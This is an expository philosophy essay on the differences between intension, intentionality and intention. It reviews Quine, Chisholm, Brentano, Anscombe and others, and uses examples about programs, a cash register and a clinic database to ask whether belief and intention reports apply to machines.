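# Intensional and intentional verbs, and whether machines believe or intend

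## Intension, intentionality and intention

Intension, intentionality and intention are three terms from the philosophy of language, mind and action. They sound almost alike and share a Latin root, and philosophers of the last century often spelled one of them like another. The intension of a term is roughly what it means, as opposed to the things it applies to. Intentionality is the property of being about something, which beliefs, hopes, sentences and pictures can have, among other things. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something. Arguments over whether computer programs have minds draw on all three, and a point that establishes one of them can easily be mistaken for a point that establishes another.

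Take two sentences that someone might say of a computer program:

- The program believes the door is open.
- The program intends to open the door.

The program might be a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict how text continues. Or it might be an AI agent, software that runs such a model in a loop and turns its outputs into actions, such as running code or releasing a lock.

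Anyone who asserts the first sentence says that the program is in a state whose content is that the door is open. The speaker makes no claim about whether the door is actually open, and if it is shut, the program is wrong. The speaker also makes no claim about what the program will do. If programs can believe anything, a program that only kept a log of doors and could not move them could believe this.

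The second sentence also commits the speaker to the claim that the program is settled on an action. It does not commit the speaker to what will happen to the door, since the motor may jam or a technician may cut the power.

"Believes" takes a clause and "intends" takes an infinitive, but each sentence joins a kind of attitude to a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the two parts with "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist". The clause after "that", which could stand alone as a sentence, gives the content. The verb gives the attitude, which can change while the content stays the same, as when Ava hopes, fears or doubts that Jospin is a Socialist. Philosophers call such a state a propositional attitude. A statement that credits someone or something with a propositional attitude, as both sentences about the program do, is an ascription.

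### Extension and intension

The standard illustration of intension comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which defines the extension of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. Quine compares "creature with a heart" with "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ also has the other, as Quine says is perhaps the case, the two phrases apply to the same animals and so have the same extension. They still differ in meaning, or intension, because a student could understand both phrases without knowing that the organs go together.

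Names and descriptions of single things can also differ in meaning while picking out the same thing. Quine borrowed an example from the German logician Gottlob Frege. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" both name the planet Venus, but people had to discover this through astronomical observation because thinking about the words could not reveal it. In Quine's other example, "9" and "the number of planets" picked out the same number in 1951. They stopped doing so in 2006, when astronomers reclassified Pluto, although the meaning of "9" did not change.

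Quine was skeptical of intensions. He thought that once we distinguish meaning from reference, we might well give up meanings as "obscure intermediary entities". The adjectives "extensional" and "intensional" are useful even to someone who agrees with him, because they describe how sentences behave and can be used without a view about what meanings are.

A sentence, or the verb that governs it, is extensional if replacing one term with another term for the same thing never changes whether the sentence is true, and if the things it mentions must exist for it to be true. It is intensional if either condition fails. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives an example in which Jones is, unknown to his neighbours, the Mad Strangler. "Sit next to" is extensional, so anyone who sits next to Jones on a bus also sits next to the Mad Strangler, whether or not they realise it. "Believe"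 is intensional, because a passenger can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is.

The same is true of the program. Suppose a burglar used the door last week. A speaker who says that the program believes the door is open is not also saying that it believes the door the burglar used is open. Quine called this failure of substitution referential opacity. It is a feature of the report and does not depend on whether the believer formed the belief deliberately, by accident or in infancy.

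### Intentionality

Dennett and Haugeland explain intentionality with a t as aboutness. A belief about icebergs has this property and an iceberg does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains it the same way and also applies it to desires, regrets, memories and perceptions, all of which concern something beyond themselves.

The word "intentionality" comes loosely from archery. Its root is the Latin *tendere*, to stretch, and the Stanford Encyclopedia compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. In *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1981) traced *intendere animum in*, to aim the mind at something, to *intendere arcum in*, to aim a bow at something.

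Medieval writers then used the noun *intentio* in two ways. In logic it meant a concept, something present to the mind and true of things outside it. In the theory of action it meant something much closer to the modern "intention". Thomas Aquinas held that *intentio* is properly an act of the will (McDonnell 2015, *Understanding and Assessing “Brentano’s Thesis” in Light of His Modification*). He reserved it for ends that the agent can bring about, so wanting good weather tomorrow would not count as *intentio*.

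The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the vocabulary back in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, and stretched it over the whole of mental life. Every mental phenomenon, he wrote, includes something as an object within itself: in judgement one affirms or denies something, in love one loves something, in desire one desires something. He called this the "intentional inexistence" of an object and said that no physical phenomenon shows anything like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds three theses in the passage:

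1. Mental states such as loving, believing and hoping are directed towards things other than themselves.
2. The objects of those states have intentional inexistence.
3. All mental states, and only mental states, exhibit intentionality.

The third is what most people now mean by "Brentano's thesis".

Brentano's 1874 account of intentionality differs considerably from what later readers took it to be. According to Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, "inexistence" means that the object exists in the mental act, not that it doesn't exist. By "physical phenomena" Brentano meant appearances, such as a sound heard or a colour seen. He was separating mental acts, such as hearing, from what appears in them, such as the sound, to give psychology its own subject matter within the data of consciousness. He added only in a 1911 appendix that someone who thinks of something must exist, while the thing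 thought of need not.

Philosophers have often cited Brentano's thesis as a reason why the mind cannot be the brain, and this reason would also count against a computer having a mind. Dennett and Haugeland read the thesis as a claim that mental phenomena could not be a kind of physical phenomena. Crane denies that Brentano used his criterion to refute physicalism, the view that everything is physical. On Crane's reading, which stays closer to the 1874 text, the original thesis distinguishes one kind of appearance from another and leaves open what sort of object can have a mind.

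Philosophers have disputed both halves of the third thesis, that all mental phenomena are about something and that only mental phenomena are. Against the first, some hold that the warmth of the sun on one's face is a bare feeling that represents nothing, even if it prompts the judgement that the day is sunny. Against the second, words, signposts and paintings are about things but are not mental, though the usual reply is that they get their aboutness from the people who make and use them. In a less familiar objection, Place argued in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality* that ordinary physical dispositions also have directedness. The fragility of a glass, one might say, is directed at a breaking that may never happen. If Place is right, directedness is common outside minds, and finding it in a machine would show little about whether the machine has a mind.

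### Intention

An intention is one of many kinds of state that have intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes it by its role in bringing about action, which beliefs, hopes and fears do not play in the same way. Someone who intends to open a door is in a state that is about a door. So is someone who remembers the door, dreads it or doubts that it is open, but that person need not be settled on doing anything.

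Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, introduced the subject under three headings: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Someone who says "I am going to open the door" expresses an intention for the future. Opening the door on purpose, rather than by accident, is an intentional action. If the person opens it to let in some air, letting in air is the intention with which they act. Being settled on doing something is closest to the first heading, since a person can be settled on an action for weeks before doing it.

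Reports of intention are also intensional with an s, which is one reason the terms get confused. In her later essay, Anscombe imagined a man who means to use a certain pen and learns, to his dismay, that it is Smith's. He meant to use that pen but did not mean to use Smith's pen, although it was the same pen and the same act.

### The spelling trap

The classic papers sometimes use "intentional" where these definitions call for "intensional". Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957), which did much to bring Brentano to English-speaking philosophers, says that "looks for", "expects" and "believes" occur in "intentional" sentences, whereas "sits in", "eats" and "shoots" do not. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in a tub that did not exist. Crane observes that Chisholm's three marks of such sentences are tests for what logicians now call intensional contexts.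 Chisholm's "intentional" should therefore usually be read as "intensional". Chisholm also shifted the subject somewhat, from mental phenomena to the sentences that describe them.

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) capitalised "Intentional" when he meant the notion derived from Brentano, so that nobody would confuse it with intentional action, "meaning what one intends to do". He included intentions among the things one may ascribe to a system, alongside beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and hunches. But in the footnote explaining the capital, he treats Intentionality as a feature of idioms and contexts, and tests for it by substitution. His usage therefore distinguishes aboutness from acting on purpose but conflates it with the logic of reports.

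Anscombe knew of the spelling "intensional", with an s. She credited it to Sir William Hamilton, the nineteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wanted the old logical word "intention" to look more like "extension". She kept the t because she thought the logical word was really connected with intention in action. What a person does is intended only under some descriptions. An intention can be indefinite, as when someone means to put a book on the table but nowhere in particular on it. The intended act may also fail to happen, as in a slip of the pen. Verbs such as "think of" and "worship" have parallel features. One can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, and the Greeks worshipped Zeus, who does not exist.

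John Searle, an American philosopher of language and mind, took the opposite view and called the resemblance between the words an "obvious pun", a remark discussed in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*. The two views can be reconciled, because Anscombe's parallel explains how words for aiming came to be used for thought in general but gives no reason to suppose that someone who thinks of Zeus intends something.

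The confusion predates these authors' spellings and persists. McDonnell reports that Brentano's widening of the word led some to class him with Schopenhauer's followers, as though by the "object" of a mental act he had meant a goal that the act strives for. An online transcription of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* has "intention (or meaning)" where Quine's 1951 text has "intension". In *Categories of Intentionality*, McGinn would replace "intentionality" with "reference", partly because its only verb is the misleading "intend".

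Writers now usually use "intensional" for words and sentences and "intentionality" for aboutness. "Intentional" can still mean either "about something" or "done on purpose". "Intentional verb" is especially easy to misread. Anscombe used it for verbs like "worship" that take a certain kind of object, and on her definition neither "believe" nor "intend" strictly counts. Here it means a verb, such as "promise", that truly applies to a doing only if the doer had some intention.

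### Three questions to keep apart

When a verb is applied to a person or a machine, one can ask whether the report is intensional, whether the state or activity it describes is about anything, and whether the verb requires an intention. The answers vary independently enough that each question has to be answered separately.

| Verb | Is the report intensional? | Is the state or doing about anything? | Does the verb require an intention? |
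|---|---|---|---|
| open (a door) | No | No | No |
| see (a person) | Arguably not | Yes | No |
| believe | Yes | Yes | No |
| intend | Yes | Yes | It names one |
| promise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is based on the fact that a gust of wind can open a door. The entry for "see" follows the Internet Encyclopedia, which points out that if Jimi Hendrix saw Bob Dylan, then he saw Robert Zimmerman, whether or not he knew that Dylan was born with that name. Seeing is about something, even though swapping one name for the other keeps the report true. Conversely, Chisholm noticed that "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" passes one of his tests for intentional sentences, although it ascribes no attitude to anyone.

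The sentence "The program believes the door is open" is intensional, and if it is true, the program is in a state that is about a door. Neither point is a reason to say that the program intends to open the door, or intends anything.

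## The logical tests for intensional verbs

Two rough checks show that the sentence "The program believes the door is open" is intensional. One asks whether replacing a term with another that refers to the same thing could change whether the sentence is true, and the other asks whether the things mentioned must exist. In the 1950s philosophers turned these checks into exact tests, which they hoped would also provide a purely logical mark of the mental. This would work if reports about minds passed the tests and all other reports failed. One could then begin to investigate whether a machine had a mind by asking what kind of sentence a full description of it required.

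Chisholm devised the best-known tests. He wanted to restate Brentano's thesis, that all and only mental phenomena are directed on an object, so that readers could check it against ordinary English.

### Chisholm's three marks

The existence mark applies to a simple sentence that contains a name or description. The sentence is intensional if neither it nor its denial implies that the name or description applies to something, or that it applies to nothing. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes because neither it nor its denial implies that there are honest men or that there are none. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails because it implies that the tub exists.

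"Believes that" takes a whole clause, so Chisholm added a version of the test for clauses. A sentence passes if neither it nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes, because James could believe this, or not believe it, whether or not there are any. "He succeeded in visiting India" fails, because it implies that he visited India.

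"He is able to visit India" is a harder case. It does not imply that he will go, just as James's belief does not imply that there are tigers, so it would pass a test that used only the affirmative sentence. But its denial, "He is not able to visit India", implies that he does not visit India, so the sentence fails. Chisholm needs this result because things without minds also have abilities. A lorry may be able to carry ten tonnes without ever doing so, and that ability is not mental.

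The clause mark also excludes "know", which is less welcome. If Mary knows that the door is open, then the door is open. "See that" and "perceive that" are excluded for the same reason, which is awkward because Chisholm's book *Perceiving* is about perception. His substitution mark includes these verbs. It applies to a sentence that contains a name, paired with a true statement that the person named is also the so-and-so. If the two together do not imply the sentence with "the so-and-so" in place of the name, the original sentence is intensional. For example, most people in 1944 knew that Eisenhower was the one in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman. It does not follow that they knew that the man who would succeed Truman was the one in command, and they did not know this, since Truman was not yet President.

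A simple sentence counts as intensional if it has any of the three marks, and a compound sentence counts if any of its parts does. For example, "If Parsifal sought the Holy Grail, he was a Christian" counts because its first clause does.

In *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment*, Niel (2020) objects that the substitution mark is ad hoc. It comes from Frege, not Brentano, and Niel finds no reason to treat it as a mark of intentionality beyond the decision to do so. John may know that Ringo Starr was the Beatles' drummer without knowing that Richard Starkey was. Niel asks what John's ignorance of a name has to do with the mind's being about something. Yet without the mark, Chisholm would have to say that perceiving lacks intentionality, which Brentano would have rejected. James Cornman accepted this consequence in 1962, holding that "know", "perceive" and "remember" express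 mental activities but are not intentional.

Niel may be too harsh here. What people know about a man depends on how they think of him, and substitution shows that it does. But this dependence is a different feature from aboutness, and Niel is right that it needed its own argument.

### The cash register

With the marks in hand, Chisholm restates Brentano's thesis as a claim about two vocabularies:

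1. We never need intensional sentences to describe what is not psychological.
2. To describe believing, perceiving, wanting and the like, we need either intensional sentences or special terms that we do not need for anything non-psychological.

The clause about special terms prevents someone from evading the thesis by coining a new term. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, one could say "His perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", which has none of the marks. But nobody needs the term "deer-inclusive" to describe rocks or weather, so the new sentence still fits the thesis. Chisholm also concedes a possible exception for comparisons, such as "Some lizards look like dragons", which is true even though there are no dragons.

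People do use intensional sentences about things without minds. One of Chisholm's examples is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12". He replies that we can easily say instead that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the machine will produce a slip marked 12. This conditional keeps everything the speaker meant to say about the register without using "knows". The thesis therefore survives, because the thesis is only that we don't need intensional sentences to describe things without minds, even if we often use them.

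Can anyone do the same for people? Chisholm tries three ways of explaining belief without intensional language and thinks that all of them fail.

One way to define belief without intensional language is through the words a believer is disposed to use. A. J. Ayer suggested that a man believes in unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. But "The German word *Einhorn* refers to unicorns" is intensional, since neither it nor its denial implies that unicorns exist or that they don't. Rudolf Carnap proposed a behavioural account of what a word means to a speaker. On this account, the meaning is roughly the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm imagines a German speaker, Karl, who meets a fox and takes it for a dog. Karl is willing to call it *Hund*, so the fox meets his condition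 for *Hund*. One could revise the account so that the condition is whatever holds more often than not when Karl applies the word. But if this is the only fox Karl has ever met, the revised account implies that it does not meet his condition for *Fuchs*, the German for "fox". The obvious repair is to say that Karl applies *Hund* to what he believes to be a dog, but that uses "believes" in the definition of belief.

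A psychologist might appeal to signs instead, and propose that a bell is a sign of food to a dog because it affects the dog in a way similar to food. But this doesn't specify which effects the bell and food must share. If one is enough, every stimulus would be a sign of every other, since all stimuli cause activity in the nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it would be a sign of food only if the dog tried to eat it.

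Chisholm thinks expectation is the best hope. Perhaps to expect something is to be in a bodily state that the event would satisfy and its absence would upset. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. He might meet her but take her for someone else, and then be upset although the event occurred. He might go to the bus terminal believing it is the railway station. He might not care about his aunt, so neither outcome would satisfy or upset him. Each case calls for a qualification about what Jones takes, believes, looks for or wants.

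None of this proves that a reduction is impossible. Chisholm claims only "some justification" for applying Brentano's thesis to perceiving until someone carries one out, and he allows that simple expectancies in infants and animals may be describable without intensional terms. The cash register's paraphrase takes one line, but for a program whose next output depends on everything a user has typed so far, the corresponding list of conditionals might be far too long for anyone to write. Chisholm does not say whether a paraphrase that exists only in principle would show that we do not need the word "knows".

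### Ralph and Ortcutt

Failure of substitution also causes a problem when we try to say whom a belief is about. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, approaches this problem through an ambiguity. "I want a sloop" may mean that the speaker wants a certain sloop, or that the speaker wants "mere relief from slooplessness", which any sloop would provide. Quine calls the first reading relational and the second notional. Similarly, Ernest the sportsman normally hunts lions without hunting any individual lion. He would be hunting lions in the relational sense if he were after a particular one, such as a lion that had strayed from a circus.

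"Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has both readings:

- Notional: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy).
- Relational: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).

The symbol ∃x means "there is something, x, such that". In the notional reading, ∃x is part of what Ralph believes, so the report means only that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do. In the relational reading, ∃x stands outside the belief and governs an x inside it, which philosophers call quantifying in. The report then means that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

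Quine thought quantifying in "a dubious business" and told a story to show why. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and whom he does not suspect. They are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. So two reports seem true:

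- Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.
- Ralph does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy.

Is there someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy? Ortcutt is the obvious candidate, but the x in the relational reading stands for Ortcutt himself, under no description, and Ralph's opinion of him seems to depend on the description. If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, we seem to have to say that he believes that Ortcutt is a spy while sincerely denying the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy". Quine argued that if we accept both of the reports above as they stand, neither relates Ralph to any man, and a quantifier outside a "believes that" clause cannot bind an x inside it. Yet we can hardly give up saying that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

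Quine's repair was to let belief relate either two things or three. In "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy", it relates Ralph and a proposition. In "Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt", it relates Ralph, an attribute and a man. Ortcutt's name is now outside the part of the report that resists substitution, so another name for him, or the variable x, can replace it without changing whether the report is true. On this account, Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt and also believes not being a spy of Ortcutt. That does not make him irrational, because it does not follow that he believes the combined attribute, being both a spy and not a spy, of anyone.

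Quine disliked propositions and attributes, which he called "creatures of darkness", and replaced them with sentences and parts of sentences. On this account, Ralph "believes-true" an English sentence. The believer need not understand the sentence. Quine says we may describe a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse's fearing true an English sentence, much as we may call a prehistoric ocean current clockwise although there were no clocks.

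In *Relational Belief*, Salmon (1995) replies that the argument against quantifying in is fallacious. His example is "In 1978, x was a Republican", considered while George Bush senior is President. The sentence is true if "George Bush" replaces x but false if "the United States President" does, since Jimmy Carter was President in 1978. It still makes sense to ask whether Bush himself, however described, was a Republican that year, and he was. Salmon adds that Bertrand Russell had already, in 1905, allowed for such a question about belief. Besides the propositions about the man in the hat and the man at the beach, there is a proposition with Ortcutt himself as a constituent, and Ralph either believes it or does not. Salmon says that someone may find such propositions implausible, but not incoherent.

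Crawford (2008) defends Quine in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, but concedes that the step from failed substitution to the absence of any relation between Ralph and Ortcutt looks like a non sequitur. He also points out that Quine gives no reason why a man could not deny a sentence and still believe what it says. Quine's strong conclusion, that quantifying in is nonsense, therefore looks doubtful. But he was right to warn that an argument can go wrong if it switches between a report that permits substitution and one that forbids it, because the two reports give different information about Ralph.

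Notional and relational reports are not always easy to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a driver looking for the exit of an unfamiliar car-hire lot and says that there is no exit such that the driver is looking for it. Crawford considers a similar case, a driver in an underground car park with one exit, and holds that the search relates him to that exit, wherever it is. Crawford treats the notional–relational distinction as one between two kinds of state of mind, not as Quine's distinction between two-term and three-term belief.

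### One premise, two morals

Quine came to agree with Chisholm that "believe", "want" and related verbs cannot be explained without using other terms of the same kind. In 1960 he connected this to his own thesis about translation. He argued that rival schemes for translating a speaker's words can each fit everything the speaker is disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Belief reports have the same problem, because they put someone's belief into the reporter's own words.

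Quine then drew the opposite conclusion from Brentano's. Brentano held that because intentional idioms do not reduce to physical ones, they are indispensable and deserve a science of their own, while Quine concluded that they have no foundation and that a science of them would be empty. He proposed a double standard that left everyday talk of beliefs alone. An account of the ultimate structure of reality may use only the vocabulary of direct quotation and of the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms, but "believes" and "wants" may stay when the aim is to clear up a verbal confusion or make an inference easier. He thought of a belief report as a small piece of acting, in which the reporter imagines being in the state of another person, or even a mouse, and says what would then come naturally.

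Quine, who drew his examples in *Word and Object* from belief, searching and hunting, rejected a science of the intentional outright. Girle (2010), in *Three Contrasts in Quine on Modality*, finds this "quite wilful" and says that one can accept such a science without accepting Brentano's account of it. The objection seems fair as far as it goes. Showing that a vocabulary does not reduce to physics does not by itself show that it describes nothing real. Quine also needed his thesis about translation, and a reader who doubts that thesis has little reason to accept his conclusion.

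Quine's strict standard also applies to both people and machines. It excludes Ralph's belief about Ortcutt as well as the cash register's knowledge of arithmetic, so nobody can use it to show that people have something machines lack.

### Whether the marks pick out minds

Even if the idioms cannot be reduced, the tests might still separate sentences about minds from other sentences. The hardest cases for this idea are sentences that pass the tests but have nothing to do with minds.

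Substitution also fails in sentences about necessity, even when they are not about anyone's thoughts. It is necessary that 8 is greater than 7, and the number of planets is 8, but it is not necessary that the number of planets is greater than 7, because the solar system could have formed with fewer. Quine suggested reading "necessarily" as a comment on a quoted sentence, so that the first claim means that "8 is greater than 7" is true by virtue of its meaning. If that works everywhere, Chisholm can treat necessity as he treated the cash register. If science needs a notion of necessity that cannot be read this way, the half of his thesis about non-psychological description is false.

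Everyday verbs can have some marks of intensionality without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three marks that linguists and philosophers now use: substituting another term for the same thing can change the truth value, the object can be unspecific (a sloop, but no particular one), and the object need not exist. "Seek" and "want" have all three. "Need" has the last two, because a team can need a better coach, though no particular one, even if none exists. But it lacks the first, because a dehydrated man who thinks that H2O is rat poison still needs H2O, even if he doesn't want it. "Reserve" is similar in that a diner can reserve a table without reserving any particular table. "Admire" has the first mark, as you can admire Mark Twain and not Samuel Clemens if you don't know that they are the same man, but it is hard to hear a sense in which you admire an author but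 no particular one. If these marks had a single source in the mind's directedness, we would expect them to occur together.

In *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, Place (1996) proposes to split the marks into two groups and denies that either is peculiar to the mental. He starts from a claim by C. B. Martin and K. Pfeifer that physical dispositions satisfy all the usual criteria of intentionality. Place tests the claim on two sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". Both states are directed at events that may never happen, and both leave the details open. Joe need not want an apple of any particular size, and the pane is not liable to break into any particular number of pieces. Place therefore concludes that directedness marks dispositions in general.

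The two sentences differ under substitution. Joe may want to eat the red apple on the left without wanting to eat the apple that Jane picked, although they are the same apple. Place could not construct such a failure for the glass. Martin and Pfeifer had offered an example about an acid able to turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object at a certain spot, but Place argues that it works only by narrowing a disposition to a single event, which a disposition never is.

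Place thinks that failure of substitution marks quotation rather than the mental. In "Philip believes that Tully denounced Catiline", "Philip said that Tully denounced Catiline" and "Philip uttered the words 'Tully denounced Catiline'", we cannot replace "Tully" with "Cicero", another name for the same Roman, in each case because the change would misreport what Philip said or would say. Place's best evidence builds on Donald Davidson's observation that names for the same thing are interchangeable when we attribute an attitude to an animal. Place supposes that Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and that Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. We cannot conclude that Joe is pleased that the Bishop has returned if Joe is a man who does not know that Victor is the Bishop, but we can if Joe is a dog. The dog has no words for us to misquote, so we use "Victor" only to tell the listener whose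 return pleased it.

If Place is right, a report about a system that produces sentences, such as a large language model, may resist substitution simply because of the words the system would produce, whether or not it believes anything. But his account has gaps. "Necessarily" resists substitution without reporting anyone's words, unless Quine's reading of it succeeds. Place also notes that the substitution test leaves out reports about animals and infants, as well as "watch" and "listen to", which are surely psychological verbs.

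Searle objects to the whole method. In *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts* (1983), he calls it a mistake to infer that intentional states are intensional because reports of them are. The report "James believes there are tigers in India" can be true whether or not there are tigers there, but James's belief is true only if there are. Likewise, the truth of a report of Ralph's belief about the man in the brown hat can depend on its wording, but the belief itself is true if Ortcutt is a spy, whatever anyone calls him. Searle separates three questions: what features the states have, how ordinary speech represents them, and how a formal logic could best do so. Chisholm's marks concern the second question, and Quine's notation the third.

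Niel makes a related objection, drawing on Brentano. For Brentano, the basic mental act is a presentation, in which something simply appears to the mind, and judgement builds on that. Chisholm's favourite form, a person plus "believes that" plus a clause, starts with judgement, and Niel thinks this leaves out any aboutness that comes before language. The objection is stronger against the clause mark than against the existence mark, since one can look for an honest man without judging that there is one.

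### Two records for one man

In an invented example, a clinic keeps a database of patients. A man registers while living at 14 Elm Street and tells the receptionist that he is allergic to penicillin. Years later he moves to 9 Station Road and registers again. The new receptionist does not find his old record and enters "none" under allergies. The database now holds two unlinked records for the same man.

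According to the database, the patient at 14 Elm Street is allergic to penicillin. That patient is also the patient at 9 Station Road, but it is not true that, according to the database, the patient at 9 Station Road is allergic to penicillin. Substitution fails, as it did for Ralph. The other two marks are also present. The database may record that a patient has an allergy whether or not he has one, and it may list a patient who does not exist, because a test record was never deleted. Ortcutt's puzzle also arises when we ask whether there is someone whom the database lists as allergic to penicillin. The database lists this one man both as allergic and as not allergic, though no single record does both.

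Few people would say that the database believes anything about the man. Chisholm could treat the database as he treated the cash register, by saying that if you type "14 Elm Street" and open the allergies field, the screen will show "penicillin". Place could say that "according to the database" introduces a quotation of what someone has stored. The records are about the patient at least in the sense that the staff use them to keep track of him.

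Substitution fails here because the database has two records for the same man and nothing that links them. Ralph likewise has two unconnected ways of identifying Ortcutt, so this structure cannot be what makes Ralph a believer. If a clerk merged the two records, the substitution would go through, but the database would be no more or less a believer than before.

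## Verbs that presuppose an intention

Some verbs, such as "hire", "greet", "promise" and "lie", truly apply to what someone does only if the doer had some intention. If nobody at a clinic meant to hire anybody, the clinic has not hired a nurse, even if its payroll lists one. The clinic's database, however, can come to hold two records for one man without anyone having meant it to. To separate verbs that presuppose an intention from the rest, we need a way to tell when a person has acted intentionally. The best-known one comes from Anscombe's *Intention*.

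### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three senses. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, "That's what the sign said" answers the question with evidence. If the lights go out, "We blew a fuse" gives a cause. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture and goes back to his office, "He needed more coffee" gives his reason for acting. Anscombe meant the last sense.

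Anscombe identified the relevant sense of "Why?" by asking which answers reject the question. She did not want to define it as the sense that asks for a reason for acting, because that notion is about as hard to explain as intentional action itself. "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, and so does "It was involuntary", which someone might say when a doctor taps her knee and her leg kicks. "For no particular reason" answers the question without rejecting it. Narboux (2020), in *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention*, quotes her comparison with asking how much money someone has in his pocket, to which "None" is a good answer.

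Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to refill the tank that supplies a house, and he is refilling the tank to poison the people who live there, using water that someone has contaminated. Each answer to the question "Why is he doing that?" gives a wider description of what he is doing, and he is acting intentionally under all of them.

Now suppose he knows about the poison but only wants his wages. When asked why he poisoned the household, he says he didn't care about that and was just doing his usual job. By Anscombe's criterion, he refilled the tank intentionally but did not intentionally refill it with poisoned water. She called the poisoning voluntary, since he knew it would result from his pumping and could have prevented it by stopping. Narboux stresses that this distinction does not excuse him, and that he is still a murderer if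 the people die.

To explain "involuntary" without circularity, Anscombe appealed to what people know about their own movements without observing them. On Speaks's reconstruction, a person does something intentionally if she knows in this way both that she is doing it and what is causing it. Speaks objects that a man trying to make ten carbon copies at once may make all ten intentionally, although he does not know that he has succeeded until he checks. Conversely, a dizzy man may know without looking that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, but he is not falling intentionally. Despite these problems with the definition, the question "Why?" can still be used to sort verbs, because we can usually tell when it asks for someone's reason, even if nobody has defined that sense without circularity.

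Anscombe also denied that an intention is something added to a movement to make it an intentional action. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reconstructs her argument with the example of a cook who is chopping vegetables for a salad, unaware that there is soap on the board. The cook is making a salad intentionally and getting soap into it unintentionally. If the intention were a separate thing attached to the chopping, it would have to determine which descriptions of the chopping are the intentional ones, and these could include an absurd one, such as enlisting in the army. Millgram thinks this argument is weak on its own. Someone who takes intentions to be mental states, which is still the standard view, can add that such a state must fit the action it directs. On either view, hiring someone is always intentional.

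### Offending and greeting

In section 47 of *Intention*, Anscombe gives two lists of descriptions of what people do. One includes offending someone, kicking, and dropping something, which people can do intentionally or not. The other includes telephoning, greeting, signing, hiring, and marrying, which can only be voluntary or intentional.

Anscombe's wording covers the voluntary as well as the intentional, so a verb might require that an action be voluntary without requiring that it be intentional under that description. For example, the man who pumps for his wages poisons the household voluntarily but not intentionally. Yet even he intends to earn his wages by pumping, and the poisoning is voluntary because it is a known result of what he does intentionally. Anscombe did apply "voluntary" to some cases with no intention at all, such as that of a person who is pleased when someone on the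 bank pushes his punt out into the river. But nobody signs a contract or hires a nurse merely by being pleased at what happens to them, so these verbs do require some intention.

"Greet" and "hire" require an intention on each occasion, but "offend" is related to intention more loosely. A professor who tells a student that hers is the stupidest comment he has ever heard can offend her without realising that he is being rude. Anscombe thought, however, that there would be no such thing as offending people if nobody ever did it on purpose.

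### The accident test

A quick way to find these verbs is to check whether they sound odd with "accidentally" or "without meaning to". "She accidentally dropped the cup" is an ordinary sentence, but "She accidentally promised to repay him" is odd, and a listener may take it to mean that she said something he mistook for a promise. To promise, she must intend to give her word, but she need not intend to repay the money.

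The test can give the wrong result if the verb's object contains a detail the person did not know. "He accidentally hired a thief" sounds fine, although hiring requires an intention. The accident was that the person he meant to hire was a thief. We can avoid this by making the object as general as possible. "He hired somebody without meaning to hire anybody" is a contradiction.

To test whether a verb presupposes an intention, we should look for a contradiction and treat an odd-sounding sentence only as a hint of one. "She accidentally believes that the door is open" sounds odd, but believing requires no intention. The sentence may sound odd because "accidentally" goes with things people do, and believing is a state. "She believes it without having meant to" is not a contradiction, and it is true of most of what people believe.

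### Presupposition and entailment

People often say that verbs such as "lie" presuppose an intention. Strictly, a sentence presupposes a claim if someone who asserts or denies the sentence normally takes the claim for granted. Someone who says "She has stopped smoking" or "She has not stopped smoking" takes it for granted that she used to smoke. A sentence entails a claim if the sentence cannot be true unless the claim is true, and the sentence's denial need not imply anything about the claim.

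"She lied" entails that she had an intention. "She did not lie" implies nothing about her intentions, since it is true if she told the truth, made an honest mistake, or said nothing. "Greet", "hire" and "sign" also entail an intention without presupposing one. Some expressions, such as "break a promise", do presuppose an intention. "He broke his promise" and "He did not break his promise" both take for granted that he made a promise, and therefore that he once had the intention that promising requires. He may have broken it without any further intention, for example by forgetting it.

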